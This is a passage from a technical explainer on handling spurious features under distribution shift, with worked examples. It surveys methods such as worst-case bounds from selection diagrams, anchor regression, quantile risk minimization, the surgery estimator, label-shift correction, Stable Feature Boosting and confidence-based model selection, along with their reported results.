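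The break-even point also depends on how the developer scores the model. Doctors may use its probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers, and a common loss for probabilities is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the true label. When the cues disagree, the pooled model gives the spurious cue's answer a probability of only 61%, which limits its loss when that cue is wrong. With this loss, the break-even point is about 0.68 instead of 0.75.

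Choosing by average accuracy can also lead to a model that nobody should use. If the bad case has a probability of 0.20, the classifier with the spurious cue has an expected accuracy of 78%, compared with 75% for the one without it. But a hospital with a limit on risk would have to reject it, because in the bad case it is wrong nine times out of ten.

### Bounding the worst case from a diagram

In the two-cue example the developer simply assumed that $b$ could fall to 0.10. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim instead derive the worst case from a selection diagram. They start from a classifier, a loss, the diagram and data from the training environments. Then they search for the compatible causal model in which the classifier does worst:

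1. Replace each mechanism with a random choice among all possible functions of its direct causes. For a yes-or-no label with one yes-or-no cause there are only four: always yes, always no, copy the cause and reverse it. Any causal model over variables with finitely many values has an equivalent in this form.
2. Require the models of the training environments to reproduce the data observed there.
3. Require the model of the new environment to share every mechanism that has no selection node.
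4. Among the models that remain, find the one with the highest risk in the new environment.

The result is an upper bound on the risk. With unlimited data the bound is tight, so no smaller bound would be valid without further assumptions. For images and other large inputs, the search uses neural networks instead of the lists of functions. Mechanisms that the environments share use the same network weights, and training adjusts the other weights to raise the classifier's risk while still fitting the data.

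An upper bound of 1 on an error rate is valid but useless, since no error rate can exceed 1. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), which bounds treatment effects in a similar way, therefore counts an effect as partially transportable only if the bounds exclude part of the range from 0 to 1.

An example by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim includes a feature that fails the path test but whose error still has a low upper bound. All the variables are yes-or-no. The label $Y$ has ten recorded causes and is positive when an odd number of them are present, except that a hidden factor, present in 20% of cases, reverses the label. A variable $W$ records the hidden factor with some errors. $Z$ copies the label in 90% of cases and $W$ in the other 10%. For example, $Z$ could be a billing code that clerks usually take from the diagnosis but sometimes from another field. A developer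 who wanted a model to diagnose patients from their symptoms would not have intended it to use this code.

The mechanisms of the ten causes and of $W$ may differ between environments. In the new environment, $W$ gives the wrong value for the hidden factor half the time. The error rates below follow from the equations and differ slightly from the paper's printed figures.

| Classifier | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment | Highest error the diagram allows |
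|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The classifier that uses the direct causes and $W$ performs best in training, and it is wrong exactly when $W$ does not match the hidden factor. The classifier that uses only the direct causes is wrong whenever the hidden factor is present, which happens equally often everywhere. A search for invariant causes would aim to find this second classifier.

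The feature $Z$ fails the path test. Both $W$ and the label affect it, so using it as an input opens a path from the selection node on $W$ to the label. But $Z$ differs from the label only when it copies $W$, which happens in 10% of cases, and $W$ differs from the label. However $W$ and the causes change, predicting the label from $Z$ gives an error of at most 10%, half the error of predicting it from the direct causes.

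This ceiling depends on the diagram having no selection node on $Z$. If the clerks at a new hospital fill in the code by a different rule, the diagram needs that node, and the ceiling no longer holds.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim's neural-network search on this example found a worst-case error of 90% for the first classifier and 5% for $Z$. The equations allow higher errors for both. If $W$ always reverses the hidden factor, the first classifier is always wrong. If the number of causes present is almost always odd and $W$ copies the hidden factor exactly, $W$ almost always disagrees with the label, and $Z$ is wrong nearly 10% of the time. A numerical search returns the worst environment it has found, so the error it gives is a guaranteed upper bound only if the search is complete.

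They found a similar pattern in a simulation of Alzheimer's disease, in which the mechanism that determined blood pressure was different at the new hospital. Models that used blood pressure, with or without the patient's treatments, did no better than chance in the worst case. A model that used only a symptom of the disease did much better, because the disease caused the symptom in the same way at both hospitals.

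In an experiment with coloured digits, relying on the spurious feature, colour, turned out to be unsafe. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Some of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape gave the right answer only about 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in another, and the diagram allowed the way colour was chosen to change arbitrarily. In the worst case, an ordinarily trained network had an error of about 0.95, a network trained to minimize the larger of its two training risks had 0.90, and one trained with IRM had 0.65. All three did worse than guessing, which would give 0.50.

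They then turned the search into a training method. It finds the worst environment for the current classifier, adds data from that environment to a collection, retrains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst environment in the collection, and repeats. The final classifier ignored colour and had a worst-case error of about 0.25, the same as a network trained on grey images. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only this one was given the diagram.

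Colour and the billing code get different results because of where the selection node is. Colour has its own selection node, so the diagram allows its link with the label to reverse completely, and minimizing the worst case then requires dropping colour. The spurious cue in the two-cue example would also have to be dropped if its $b$ could take any value. A diagram shows which mechanisms may change but not by how much, so it supports keeping a spurious feature only if some shared mechanism limits the harm from relying on that feature.

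Even when an exact answer can't be transported to a new environment, a bound may be enough to choose a model. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe a two-variable case where the probability of the label in the new environment could lie anywhere in an interval. They choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that interval, and report that data from the new environment would not significantly improve on it.

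### Protection against shifts of limited size

Often a developer can't rule out a change but has good reason to expect it to be small. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to protect a linear model against shifts up to a size that the developer chooses. The method needs an "anchor", a variable recorded in training that affects the other variables but isn't affected by them, such as the hospital or the date.

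Let $\varepsilon_\theta = y - \theta^\top x$ be the prediction error of a model with coefficients $\theta$, and let $\bar\varepsilon_\theta$ be the part of it that the anchor predicts, such as the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[(\varepsilon_\theta - \bar\varepsilon_\theta)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\varepsilon_\theta^{\,2}\right]$$

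With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that vary systematically with the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalized training loss equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifted environments. The set contains all shifts in the directions the anchor moved the training data, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as the shifts seen in training.

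In their main example, the anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden cause $H$ affects both the feature and the label:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

The hidden cause $H$ and both noise terms each have a variance of 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$. The extra 0.67 works like a shortcut, since it predicts well only while $X$ remains as informative about $H$ as it was in training.

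Now suppose that in deployment something moves $X$ by an amount $t$ without affecting $H$, and takes the place of the anchor. The equations give an expected squared error of

$$(1-\theta)^2 t^2 + (3-\theta)^2 + (1-\theta)^2 + 1$$

The first term is the error the shortcut adds, and it grows with the square of the shift. For $\gamma = 5$ the anchor coefficient is about 1.29, so the model still relies partly on the shortcut.

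| Size of shift $t$ | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Full reliance on the shortcut and no reliance perform equally well at a shift of 2, twice the size of the shifts in training. Partial reliance does better than either for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5. The formal guarantee for $\gamma = 5$ is that no other coefficient has a lower worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

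The causal coefficient is safe here only because the shift acts on $X$. In another simulation, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden cause, and the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size. Removing the spurious part of a relation therefore doesn't protect a model against every change.

They also used the method to predict 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, with the date as the anchor. They divided the period into fifths and tested on each after training on the other four. Larger values of $\gamma$ reduced the errors on the worst days and slightly increased them on the best ones. A value of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of least squares. They chose that value from its results on the test days, so a developer who had to choose it beforehand might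 gain less.

Anchor regression's guarantee covers linear models and additive shifts in the directions that the anchor revealed. If the anchor is the hospital, and all the hospitals in training used the same scanner, the penalty gives no protection against a new scanner. The guarantee also doesn't cover a cue that reverses its meaning, as in the two-cue example, because anchor regression assumes that the link between cue and label stays fixed and only the values change.

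*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models that may face shifts in directions absent from the training data. Several values of the worst-case risk are then consistent with the training data, and the paper minimizes the highest of them. Methods that were best when the data determined the risk could be worse than others when the data did not. A benchmark whose test shifts resemble the training shifts may therefore favour the wrong method for shifts in new directions.

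### Good performance in a chosen share of environments

A developer may also accept failure in a few environments in exchange for better predictions in the rest. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and deployment environments are random draws from one distribution $Q$. They look for the model with the lowest risk limit $r$ that holds in at least a share $\alpha$ of environments:

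$$\min_{f,\, r}\ r \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{e \sim Q}\left(R_e(f) \le r\right) \ge \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the worst case, ignoring environments with zero probability, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is the median environment.

In the two-cue example, suppose that $b$ is 0.95 in 80% of environments and 0.10 in the other 20%. A developer who chooses $\alpha = 0.75$ keeps the spurious cue, because the risk is only 0.05 in more than three-quarters of environments. At $\alpha = 0.90$ the limit must also cover some of the bad environments, so it is 0.90 with the spurious cue and 0.25 with the stable cue, and the developer drops the spurious cue. Keeping it would still give higher average accuracy, since the share of bad environments is below the break-even figure of 24%. The quantile also does not depend on how bad the excluded environments are, so at $\alpha = 0.75$ the developer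 would keep the spurious cue even if $b$ were 0 in the bad environments.

Since $Q$ is unknown, the method estimates the distribution of risk from the training environments. It smooths the observed risks into a curve that extends beyond the largest of them, which allows for environments somewhat worse than any in the data. In one test environment of coloured digits, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. With a strict setting of $\alpha$, the method reached 71.4% accuracy there, compared with 27.9% for ordinary training and 72.1% for a network trained on grey images. Without an initial period of ordinary training, the method reached only 53.4%.

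Camera traps gave a more realistic test, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The network had to identify the animal species in each picture, and relying on features such as the background can cause errors at a new location. At the 90th percentile of test cameras, the loss was 2.73 after ordinary training and 1.81 with $\alpha = 0.90$. The average loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98, though Eastwood and colleagues caution that the test cameras may not be a representative sample. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the loss at the worst camera was 5.45, slightly above the 5.25 of ordinary training. This is a risk of the method, because $\alpha = 0.75$ targets good results at three-quarters of the cameras and does not guarantee them at the others.

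For $\alpha$ to be a real probability, the training environments must be a random sample of the places where people will use the model. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the model at all US hospitals. They acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds in practice, for example because hospitals share funders and suppliers. Their theory also requires many environments before $\alpha$ matches the true share closely. With only a few, a higher $\alpha$ still makes the model more conservative, but $\alpha$ is no longer a precise probability.

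A developer can calculate how many environments to test. Suppose the developer tests a finished model at $n$ randomly chosen hospitals that were not in the training data, and the spurious cue works at all of them. If a share $q$ of all hospitals were bad, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. With four hospitals, that chance stays above 5% unless $q$ exceeds 53%, so more than half of all hospitals could plausibly still be bad. To bring this upper limit on $q$ below the break-even figure of 24%, the developer needs 12 hospitals without a failure. If errors at bad hospitals are five times as harmful, the break-even figure is about 6% and the developer needs 51.

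Even a large sample of hospitals includes only those that exist when the developer draws it. A hospital that opens later may differ from all of them, and a supplier may change the watermark at every hospital in the same week. Testing at more hospitals in the same year would not show how often such changes happen.

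## Keeping the feature but correcting how it is used

A developer who keeps a spurious feature can still change how the model uses it. If one known mechanism causes the problem, the developer can remove that mechanism's influence on the prediction. If the feature means different things at different sites, unlabelled data from a new site may show what it means there. If the feature is reliable only for some cases, the model can use it only for those.

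### Cutting out one mechanism

In the lung cancer example, where a model diagnoses cancer ($T$) from chest pain ($C$) and aspirin use ($A$), only the empty set of features passed the path test, because prescribing varies between hospitals and nobody recorded smoking ($K$).

An invented example shows how much this matters. Half of the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of cancer patients and 20% of other patients have chest pain. With aspirin, those rates fall to 60% and 10%. Three hospitals differ only in which patients they give aspirin to.

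| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers on aspirin | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Non-smokers on aspirin | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Cancer among patients on aspirin | 14.8% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Cancer among patients with chest pain | 32% | 34% | 36% |
| Cancer among patients with both | 51% | 40% | 25% |

For every set of features, the predicted probability of cancer differs between hospitals, as the path test predicts, though it varies very little when chest pain is the only feature. A model fitted on both features at hospital A would predict a 51% probability of cancer for a patient at hospital C whose true probability is 25%.

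The surgery estimator, which Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed for such cases, removes only the part of the data-generating process that varies. The diagram splits the joint probability into one factor for each mechanism:

$$P(k, t, a, c) = P(k)\,P(t \mid k)\,P(a \mid k)\,P(c \mid t, a)$$

Only $P(a \mid k)$, the prescribing policy, differs between hospitals. The derivation then takes three steps:

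1. Delete $P(a \mid k)$. The remaining factors describe an imaginary hospital where somebody sets each patient's aspirin use to its observed value without regard to smoking, which is what $do(a)$ means.
2. Sum over smoking, since nobody recorded it. The first two factors become $\sum_k P(k)P(t \mid k) = P(t)$, which leaves $P(t)\,P(c \mid t, a)$.
3. Divide by the total over both values of $t$, so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to 1.

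$$P(t \mid c, do(a)) = \frac{P(t)\,P(c \mid t, a)}{\sum_{t'} P(t')\,P(c \mid t', a)}$$

The training data supply both ingredients, the overall cancer rate and the frequency of chest pain for each combination of cancer and aspirin. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 0.40$$

The same calculation gives 31% for a patient with pain and no aspirin, 5% for one with aspirin and no pain, and 3% for one with neither. A model with no features would give all four patients 10%.

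Aspirin still helps here, because pain that persists despite a painkiller is stronger evidence of cancer. The estimator discards what aspirin use indicates about smoking, which is that the patient probably smokes (at hospital A) or probably doesn't (at hospital C). The resulting rule is stable, meaning that data from any of the three hospitals would produce it. But it is exactly right only at hospital B, where prescribing is unrelated to smoking. At hospital A it estimates 40% when the true probability is 51%, so a developer whose model will only ever be used there loses accuracy by adopting the rule.

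For larger diagrams, Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every set of the remaining features and checks whether the training data determine the formula for that set. Of the formulas that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. They prove that the algorithm succeeds whenever a stable set of features exists and in some cases where none does.

The method depends heavily on the diagram, however. Heart disease can cause chest pain, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease. If nobody recorded heart disease and the analyst adds it to the diagram as a cause of both chest pain and aspirin use, $P(c \mid t, a)$ mixes the effect of aspirin with the effect of heart disease, and the mixture depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin. The data then no longer determine the value of the formula above, and the estimator falls back on the overall cancer rate.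 Recording heart disease would solve the problem.

The method can also be used when the mechanism of the label varies, in which case no set of features can be stable. It then deletes $P(t)$ as well and keeps only $P(c \mid t, a)$. For the patient with pain and aspirin, this gives $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)$, or 86%, which would be the right probability if half of all patients had cancer. It measures how strongly the symptoms indicate cancer, and a doctor would have to combine it with the local cancer rate before acting on it.

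### How the surgery estimator performed

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin diagram with linear relationships, varying how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Ordinary regression, fitted to pooled data from ten environments, had the lowest error in test environments close to those ten. Its error grew quickly in environments further from them, while the surgery estimator's stayed flat. A method that searches for a stable set of features also had flat error when it correctly chose the empty set, but that error was higher than the surgery estimator's. In 70% of 500 runs it chose all the features instead, and so did no better than ordinary regression.

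In the repeated runs, the training strengths came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the test strengths extended far outside that range, from −100 to 100. Summaries over the whole test range are almost guaranteed to favour a stable method. For a developer who expects prescribing to change only slightly, the results near the training conditions are more relevant, and regression performed better there.

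The team also used the bicycle-rental data, for which nobody knows the true diagram. They assumed that the seasons change how temperature, humidity and wind arise. They trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth, which gave eight combinations of season and year. The surgery estimator had the lowest squared error of the four methods in three combinations and the highest in two. Anchor regression was lowest or tied for lowest in the other five. The average errors were 34.7 for surgery, 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression.

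Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that surgery tended to win in the seasons where regression did badly. It won three of those four, but in the fourth its error was 54.8, the largest of any method in the whole test, compared with 47.7 for regression. On these data, protecting against arbitrary changes in the weather mechanisms did not reduce error on average.

### Three degrees of precision

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria later placed the surgery estimator in the middle of a hierarchy of stable methods (*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, 2022). The levels differ in how precisely their methods can remove an unstable arrow from the causal graph. For example, a label may affect a feature in a way that varies between environments, while an unrecorded common cause links the two in a way that does not vary.

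- **Conditioning.** The developer chooses a stable set of features. This usually means dropping the feature and anything it affects, so the model loses the stable link along with the unstable one.
- **Intervening.** The surgery estimator deletes every arrow into the feature. This also loses the stable link through the common cause, but the model can still use the feature to interpret its effects, as it used aspirin to interpret chest pain.
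- **Counterfactuals.** The developer estimates the value the feature would have had without the label's influence. This removes the unstable arrow and nothing else.

Each level includes the ones above it in the list, so a stable set of features is a special case of surgery. The more precise methods require more knowledge. Anyone can fit a conditional probability to training data, but unrecorded common causes can make an interventional formula impossible to compute. Counterfactuals generally also require assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, such as linearity.

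Subbaswamy and colleagues also show that surgery does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. Its predictions match those of ordinary training in an environment where the unstable feature takes each of its values equally often, regardless of its causes, as in hospital B above. The hardest environment may be a different one, depending on the loss function. A developer who wants the lowest worst-case risk should train for the hardest environment.

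They tested the hierarchy on 278,947 emergency-department visits, in which 2.3% of patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The unstable mechanism was the policy for ordering a lab test, so they reweighted the evaluation data to imitate a hundred hospitals with different ordering policies. One model left out the lab test and its result, and another used graph surgery. A third was trained against the worst ordering policy that could be found, which is a counterfactual method because it replaces the real policy with another.

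With squared error, the counterfactual model had the best worst-case loss, though it was only slightly better than surgery's. Surgery did better at hospitals where patients with sepsis were more likely to get the test, as one would expect at most hospitals. With log loss, the counterfactual model did worse than surgery at every policy. The team concludes that surgery might be preferable on average for these data. These findings depend on a diagram the team assumed and were obtained from simulated hospitals.

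### Correcting for a change in prevalence

None of these methods needs data from the new environment, but developers who have such data, even without labels, can do more. The simplest case is label shift, in which the label becomes more or less common while the probability of the features given the label stays the same. This happens with the clinical sign discussed earlier if the prevalence of the disease changes but the sign still appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. Label-shift correction estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled patients.

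Let $m$ be the share of patients at the new hospital who have the sign, and $p$ the unknown prevalence. Then

$$m = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1}$$

If 14% of patients at the new hospital have the sign, the prevalence there is 5%, which can be worked out without diagnosing anyone. For a model that outputs probabilities, the correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. At a training prevalence of 50%, the odds of disease given the sign are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by $0.05/0.95$ gives 0.47, or a probability of about 32%.

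The smaller the denominator, the more data this takes. If a sign appeared in 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in $m$ would become an error of ten points in $p$.

The correction also attributes every change in $m$ to prevalence. Suppose a new scanner raises the false positive rate from 10% to 20% and the true prevalence is 5%. The sign then appears in 23.5% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 17%. The link between a spurious feature and the label often varies, so label-shift correction alone is seldom enough. In 2022 Sun and colleagues proposed a related method that exploits spurious features, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* notes that the method needs labels for those features and still handles only label shifts.

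### Relearning what the feature means

The main proposal of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* is Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which relearns the link between a spurious feature and the label in each new environment. The idea is to let a stable but mediocre predictor label the new cases and to use those labels to learn how the spurious feature behaves there. Three assumptions support it:

- The relation between the stable feature $s$ and the label is the same in every environment.
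- The stable feature predicts the label at least slightly better than chance in the new environment.
- Among cases with the same label, the stable feature and the unstable feature $u$ are independent.

Label shift can violate the first assumption even for a core feature such as lung opacity. If it does, the developer would have to correct for prevalence first.

SFB then proceeds as follows:

1. Using several training environments, learn a stable predictor and a separate set of unstable features, with penalties for instability and for dependence between the two given the label.
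2. Calibrate the stable predictor, so that among cases to which it gives a probability of 75%, about 75% are positive.
3. In the new environment, turn its predictions into pseudo-labels $\hat Y$. A case with a predicted probability of 75% gets a positive pseudo-label with probability 0.75.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the pseudo-labels from the unstable features.
5. Correct that classifier for the error rates of the pseudo-labels.
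6. Combine its predictions with those of the stable predictor.

The correction in step 5 is the heart of the method. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the share of truly positive cases with a positive pseudo-label, and $\epsilon_0$ the share of truly negative cases with a negative one. A positive pseudo-label is either right or wrong, so

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid u) = \epsilon_1\,P(Y = 1 \mid u) + (1 - \epsilon_0)\left(1 - P(Y = 1 \mid u)\right)$$

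This equation needs the independence assumption. The pseudo-label depends only on the stable feature, so for cases with a given true label, its error rate is the same at every value of $u$. Solving for the quantity of interest gives

$$P(Y = 1 \mid u) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid u) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

The algebra is the same as in label-shift correction, with the pseudo-label in place of the clinical sign. The error rates come from the stable predictor's own probabilities, without any true labels. For example,

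$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[P(Y = 1 \mid s)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[P(Y = 1 \mid s)\right]}$$

In the two-cue example, the stable cue is right 75% of the time and the spurious cue is right with probability $b$, which fell to 0.10 in the test environment. The true label matches the stable cue with probability 0.75, and so, independently, does the pseudo-label. The two labels therefore agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, which is the value of both $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$. Among new cases where the spurious cue is positive, the share of positive pseudo-labels is $0.625 \times 0.10 + 0.375 \times 0.90 = 0.40$. The correction turns this into

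$$\frac{0.40 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = 0.10$$

which is the true figure. SFB has found out that the cue now points the wrong way.

Step 6 uses Bayes' rule. Because the two features are independent given the label, their evidence multiplies:

$$\text{odds}(Y \mid s, u) = \frac{\text{odds}(Y \mid s) \times \text{odds}(Y \mid u)}{\text{odds}(Y)}$$

The division is needed because both sets of odds already include the base rate, which should count only once. If both cues are positive, the odds are $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the probability of a positive label is 25%. The combined classifier always predicts the opposite of the label the spurious cue indicates, and is right 90% of the time.

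With enough unlabelled data, the accuracy in this example is the largest of $b$, $1 - b$ and 0.75, so there is no break-even point below which the spurious cue does harm. A cue that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, and the model ignores a cue with $b = 0.5$.

### What Stable Feature Boosting achieved

The paper compares SFB with ordinary training and with IRM on simulated and real data. The figures below are percentages of correct answers in the test environment.

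| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | SFB before adapting | SFB after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Two cues, not independent | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Coloured digits (ColorMNIST) | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| PACS: photographs | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| PACS: art | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| PACS: cartoons | 74.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| PACS: sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |
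| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

On the two-cue data and the coloured digits, adaptation brought SFB close to the best achievable result, about 90%. PACS contains pictures in four styles, and each network trained on three styles and classified objects in the fourth. Adaptation added two or three percentage points in each style, although ACTIR, a rival method that needs labels from the new environment to adapt, scored higher on art at 82.5%. On sketches, SFB already had most of its lead over ordinary training before it adapted. On microscope images from a hospital that was not in the training data, no method improved on ordinary training. According to the paper, SFB can help only where stable features already give an advantage, and IRM had none on these images.

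The coloured digits also show why the pseudo-labels must come from a stable predictor. When the colours were completely reversed, an ordinary network got 7.6% of the digits right. After retraining all its layers on its own predictions, it got none right, because those predictions were based on colour. SFB got 98.9%. When colour carried no information, SFB scored 69.2% and IRM 69.9%, so SFB lost little accuracy by trying to use it.

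For this dataset, however, the researchers used labelled data from the test environment to choose the training settings of every method, including SFB. The adaptation step used no such labels, but a developer without them could not have tuned the initial training in the same way.

### When independence or calibration fails

An example in the paper's appendix proves that SFB needs some assumption like independence. Let $s$ and $u$ be two separate coin flips. Under one rule, the label is positive when both are heads. Under another, it is positive when $s$ is heads and $u$ is tails. Heads on $u$ therefore favours a positive label under the first rule and rules it out under the second. No method could tell which rule applies, because the relation between $s$ and the label is the same under both, and so are the unlabelled data.

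In practice, the more likely danger is that the two features share their errors. Suppose SFB's unstable feature is a written note that repeats the radiologist's reading of lung opacity. Where the note is positive, 75% of the pseudo-labels are positive, and the correction gives $(0.75 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 1.5$. SFB caps this at 1, which treats the note as always right. The combined model then assigns every patient a probability of 0 or 1 and is wrong about a quarter of them, because it has counted the same evidence twice.

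Milder violations may do less harm. In the second row of the table, the stable cue directly affects the spurious one, so the two are not independent given the label, yet SFB still reached 88.6%. The paper suggests that the dependence may be weak in that test environment. It also argues informally that the correction usually brings the classifier closer to the best possible one even without independence, but acknowledges that this is not a proof.

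Poor calibration can cancel the benefit. Suppose that the stable predictor in the two-cue example is still right 75% of the time but reports a probability of 95%. SFB would then calculate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ as 0.905, when they are really 0.725. Its estimate of $P(Y = 1 \mid u)$ for a positive spurious cue would be 0.28 instead of 0.10. The stable predictor's exaggerated odds of 19 to 1 would always outweigh this estimate, so accuracy would stay at 75%.

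The paper measured these effects on the coloured digits, averaging over three training runs. Without correction or calibration, SFB reached 78.0%. Correcting the pseudo-labels raised this to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure with the combined predictions as new pseudo-labels raised it to 88.7% after five rounds, close to the 89.0% SFB reached when adapting with true labels. The mathematical guarantee covers only the first round.

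The correction needs much more data when the stable predictor is weak. It divides by $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1$, which is 0.25 for a stable cue that is right 75% of the time and 0.04 for one that is right 60% of the time. A sampling error of two percentage points in the share of positive pseudo-labels therefore becomes an error of 8 points with the first cue and 50 with the second.

### Using the feature only in some contexts

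SFB learns one meaning for the feature in each environment, but a feature can be reliable in some cases and misleading in others within the same environment. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can see the speed of the car in the next lane. If that car runs a red light or slows down to turn, the self-driving car should ignore its speed. If it brakes at a pedestrian crossing, it may be hiding someone who is about to step out, and the self-driving car should brake too. A model that always uses the neighbour's speed, or always ignores it, is therefore dangerous in one of these situations.

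The method trains two models. People first mark which features a good predictor should rely on in each case, for a small part of the training data. The first model learns to predict these marks and applies them to the rest of the data. The second learns the task while the training procedure scrambles or deletes the features that the first model marked as spurious for each case. This can work better than training a single model if it is easier to learn when a feature matters than to learn the whole task.

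One test used the waterbird photographs, where the background is usually a spurious feature. Ghosal and colleagues blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, which made the background useful evidence in those pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 67%. A standard method that minimizes worst-group error, used without information about which pictures were blurred, lowered that accuracy to 60%. The two-model method reached 72.8% with marks on a tenth of the training data, about the same as a worst-group method that used the context of every training picture.

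In another test, a program learned to drive a simulated car up a hill by imitating an expert. Such a program normally does worse if it copies its own previous action. Where noise hid the car's velocity, however, the previous action helped show which way the car was heading. The average score was −194.0 when the program always had access to the previous action, −170.4 when it never did, and −139.5 when the two-model method decided whether to provide it (higher is better).

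The evidence from real traffic is more limited. Ghosal and colleagues tested the two-model method on Waymo driving data, where the task was to predict a vehicle's path and human annotators had marked the other road users that a driver would ignore. They removed those road users before testing. The average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path was 0.774 with the two-model method, compared with 0.817 with ordinary training. The model that predicted the annotators' marks was right 84.9% of the time. The result shows that the path predictor depended less on irrelevant road users, but not that it would react to the right car at a crossing. The method also assumes that the training data includes every context the model will meet in deployment.

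### Choosing between models by their confidence

Marking features takes human effort, and for many datasets nobody has done it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, instead start from several trained models, including at least one that relies on the shortcut and one that mostly avoids it. On the original waterbird photographs, the shortcut model was right 97% to 99% of the time when the background matched the bird, and about 76% of the time when it did not. The more robust model did worse on the matching photographs, at 93% to 95%, but better on the others, at about 87%.

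Chen and colleagues first calibrate the models on held-out data from the training distribution. They then group the unlabelled deployment cases into clusters of about 50 similar cases and, for each cluster, use the model with the highest average confidence. They assume that deployment changes only the mix of subpopulations, such as waterbirds on land, and that the relation between features and label within each subpopulation stays the same.

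Tests of the method used mixtures that ranged from only matching to only mismatched cases. The main measure, regret, is the average shortfall in accuracy compared with whichever single model was best for each group.

| Dataset | Regret of the best single model | Regret of averaging the models | Regret of selecting by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 6.0 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
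| MetaShift (objects in different settings) | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On the three image datasets, selection recovered at least half of what the best single model lost. On text, where the clusters did not correspond to the subpopulations, averaging the models did better. On the waterbirds, all of the advantage over averaging came from clustering, since the method's regret was 2.8, the same as averaging, when it chose a model separately for each picture. A developer therefore needs a batch of deployment cases to cluster, which a doctor with a single patient does not have. Chen and colleagues advise against using the method where the shortcut corresponds to a protected attribute such as race, gender or age.

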